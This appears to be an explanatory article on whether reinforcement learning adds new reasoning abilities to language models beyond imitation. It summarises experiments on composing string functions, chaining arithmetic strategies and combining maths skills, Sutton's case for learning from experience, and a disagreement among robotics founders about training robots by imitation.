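Training on a single problem gives more evidence that RL can bring out existing ability. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model one maths problem, which it attempted once per round. After about 200 rounds, its accuracy on a large maths test rose from about 2% to 40%. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so 200 of them carry at most 25 bytes, far too little to teach a subject. Part of the gain may come from learning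 to present answers correctly. However, an OLMo model trained with RL on one problem learned to solve that problem but did not improve on others.

Whether a solution counts as "already in" the base model also depends on how many attempts the test allows. If the model finds a solution once in a million attempts, a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly miss it. RL that makes the model find it reliably will then appear to have created a new ability, and for practical purposes it will have done so.

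### Combining known functions

Most maths tests cannot show whether a model has learned something new, because nobody knows exactly what it saw in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing names for 25 functions that change strings of letters. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds a reversed copy to the end. Applying them in that order turns "hello" into "helo" and then "helooleh", while the opposite order gives "heloleh".

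The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. They then trained it on combinations of two functions without showing it the definitions again. They trained one copy with RL and another with repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning. The test used functions that had not appeared in this second stage, so the models could not have memorised the combinations. The table gives approximate percentages of correct answers.

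| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

RL on pairs also helped with four functions, where the model reached about 15%. The skill carried over to the arithmetic game Countdown. A model that knew basic Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After RL on a mixture of single string functions and pairs, it solved 35%, with no RL on Countdown. A model with the same string training but no basic Countdown skills failed completely.

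These results differ from those of Yue and colleagues. On combinations of five functions, the RL-trained model's lead over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. On one or two functions, which the original model could often solve, the lead shrank with more attempts. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest that earlier tests found no new skills because they used problems the base models could already solve, so RL did little to reward new skills.

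RL and rejection fine-tuning used the same reward, so the reward alone cannot explain why their results were so different. One possible reason is that rejection fine-tuning imitates correct answers even when the reasoning behind them was faulty. For example, a model that forgets to remove repeated letters will still get the right answer for "cat", which has none. Both methods reinforce that attempt, but only RL also penalises the omission when it gives a wrong answer for "hello". After rejection fine-tuning, more than half of the model's failures on problems combining three functions came from ignoring the combination. After RL on pairs, this error disappeared, and most failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

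That cannot be the whole explanation, since repeated filtering should also gradually favour a method that succeeds more often. The two training runs also differed in learning rate, batch size and how often the model generated new attempts, and the comparison does not separate their effects. In Hou and colleagues' matched-data comparisons, imitation did nearly as well as RL, but the best demonstrations came from a model already trained with RL.

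A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch to simplify strings of symbols, so they knew everything in its training data and could check every step. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first but then stopped improving the model, which took many invalid shortcuts. RL first made the basic steps more reliable, then combined several of them into valid larger steps that the model reused. In a test on simplifying logic circuits, RL let Qwen3-4B find short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found within 1,024 before training.

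### What RL needs to start from

Other experiments find that RL cannot teach a model to combine skills unless earlier training has shown it how. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10, so 10 + 1 = 0. In some problems, the model gets a starting number and must find the result of several operations, which suits working forwards. In others, it gets the result and must find the starting number, which suits working backwards.

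The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on demonstrations of one strategy or both, using problems with two to five steps, and then applied RL. The table shows percentage accuracy on problems with six to nine steps.

| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Both strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.5 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| SFT, then RL on 2–5 steps | 18.4 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| SFT, then RL on 6–9 steps | 50.8 | 58.3 | 95.7 |

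RL taught the model which strategy to use for each kind of problem if it had already learned both, but did not teach it a strategy it lacked. RL on harder problems also made the backward strategy itself more reliable, but RL on easy problems did not. These results suggest that how much RL achieves can depend on how varied the earlier demonstrations are.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tried chains of three to five problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL helped only if the SFT data already included chains of two. They acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. Similarly, Ma and Anand (2026) found in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* that SFT taught models to combine steps when writing small programs. RL preserved this ability but did not extend it to longer combinations. They also found that a handful of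 examples with no shortcut to the answer worked better than ten times as many examples with a shortcut.

In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) propose that RL extends a model's abilities only where SFT has already taught the basic skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had the individual skills but still did not learn to chain them, so having the skills may be necessary but is not sufficient.

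The difficulty of the RL problems may explain part of the conflict. Yuan and colleagues trained on the shortest possible combinations, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of including at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 0.8%. When every attempt in a group fails, all of them get the same reward, so a model trained by comparing attempts within a group learns nothing from them.

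The choice of RL problems matters in other experiments too. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with RL on separate maths skills and found that they mostly failed on problems that combined two of those skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of linked maths problems. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy, against 40% after RL on single problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, against 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on the skills separately is not enough for combined tasks.

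Even when RL teaches a model to combine skills, some combinations can remain hard. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that RL on Countdown generalised to problems with more numbers and to expressions with unfamiliar structures. But the models learned to split a problem into two balanced parts before they learned long one-sided chains, and some of those chains remained difficult.

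### Sutton and the robotics founders

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, argues that imitation is the wrong foundation for intelligence. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, write that human data cannot contain discoveries people have not yet made, so AI systems will have to learn mainly from their own experience. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel the same year, Sutton added that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and that without a goal it has no standard for judging actions. Patel replied that imitation could still be a good starting point for learning from experience.

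Sutton's point about goals applies to pure imitation, but less to current language models, which often get a goal from a checker after pretraining. Such systems have already surpassed human results. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct after a computer had checked every step. Models like Claude are trained with both imitation and RL, so the proof does not isolate what imitation contributed.

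The same disagreement affects how robotics companies spend money. *China's robotics sector is split on how to best train machines* (Gordon, 2026) reports a dispute between two company founders at a conference in Macau on 2 December 2026. Tianlan Shao of Mech-Mind Robotics called it "a hoax that robots learn from human behavior" and said that 99% of a robot's impressive abilities come from elsewhere. He pointed to chess, where the best programs do not need human games. Michael Hsu of PaXini AI, which makes touch sensors, replied that recorded human actions are the fastest way to train a machine and that trial and error is very slow.

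Most companies currently side with Hsu and train humanoid robots mainly by imitation. China has state-backed centres where workers guide robots through tasks in mock kitchens and care rooms. Companies use RL mostly for walking and balance, which robots can practise cheaply in simulation. Shao's chess example fits walking and balance better than kitchen work. A chess program can play millions of games at almost no cost, and the rules determine who won, but a robot learning to cook has to handle real objects, and someone has to judge the meal.
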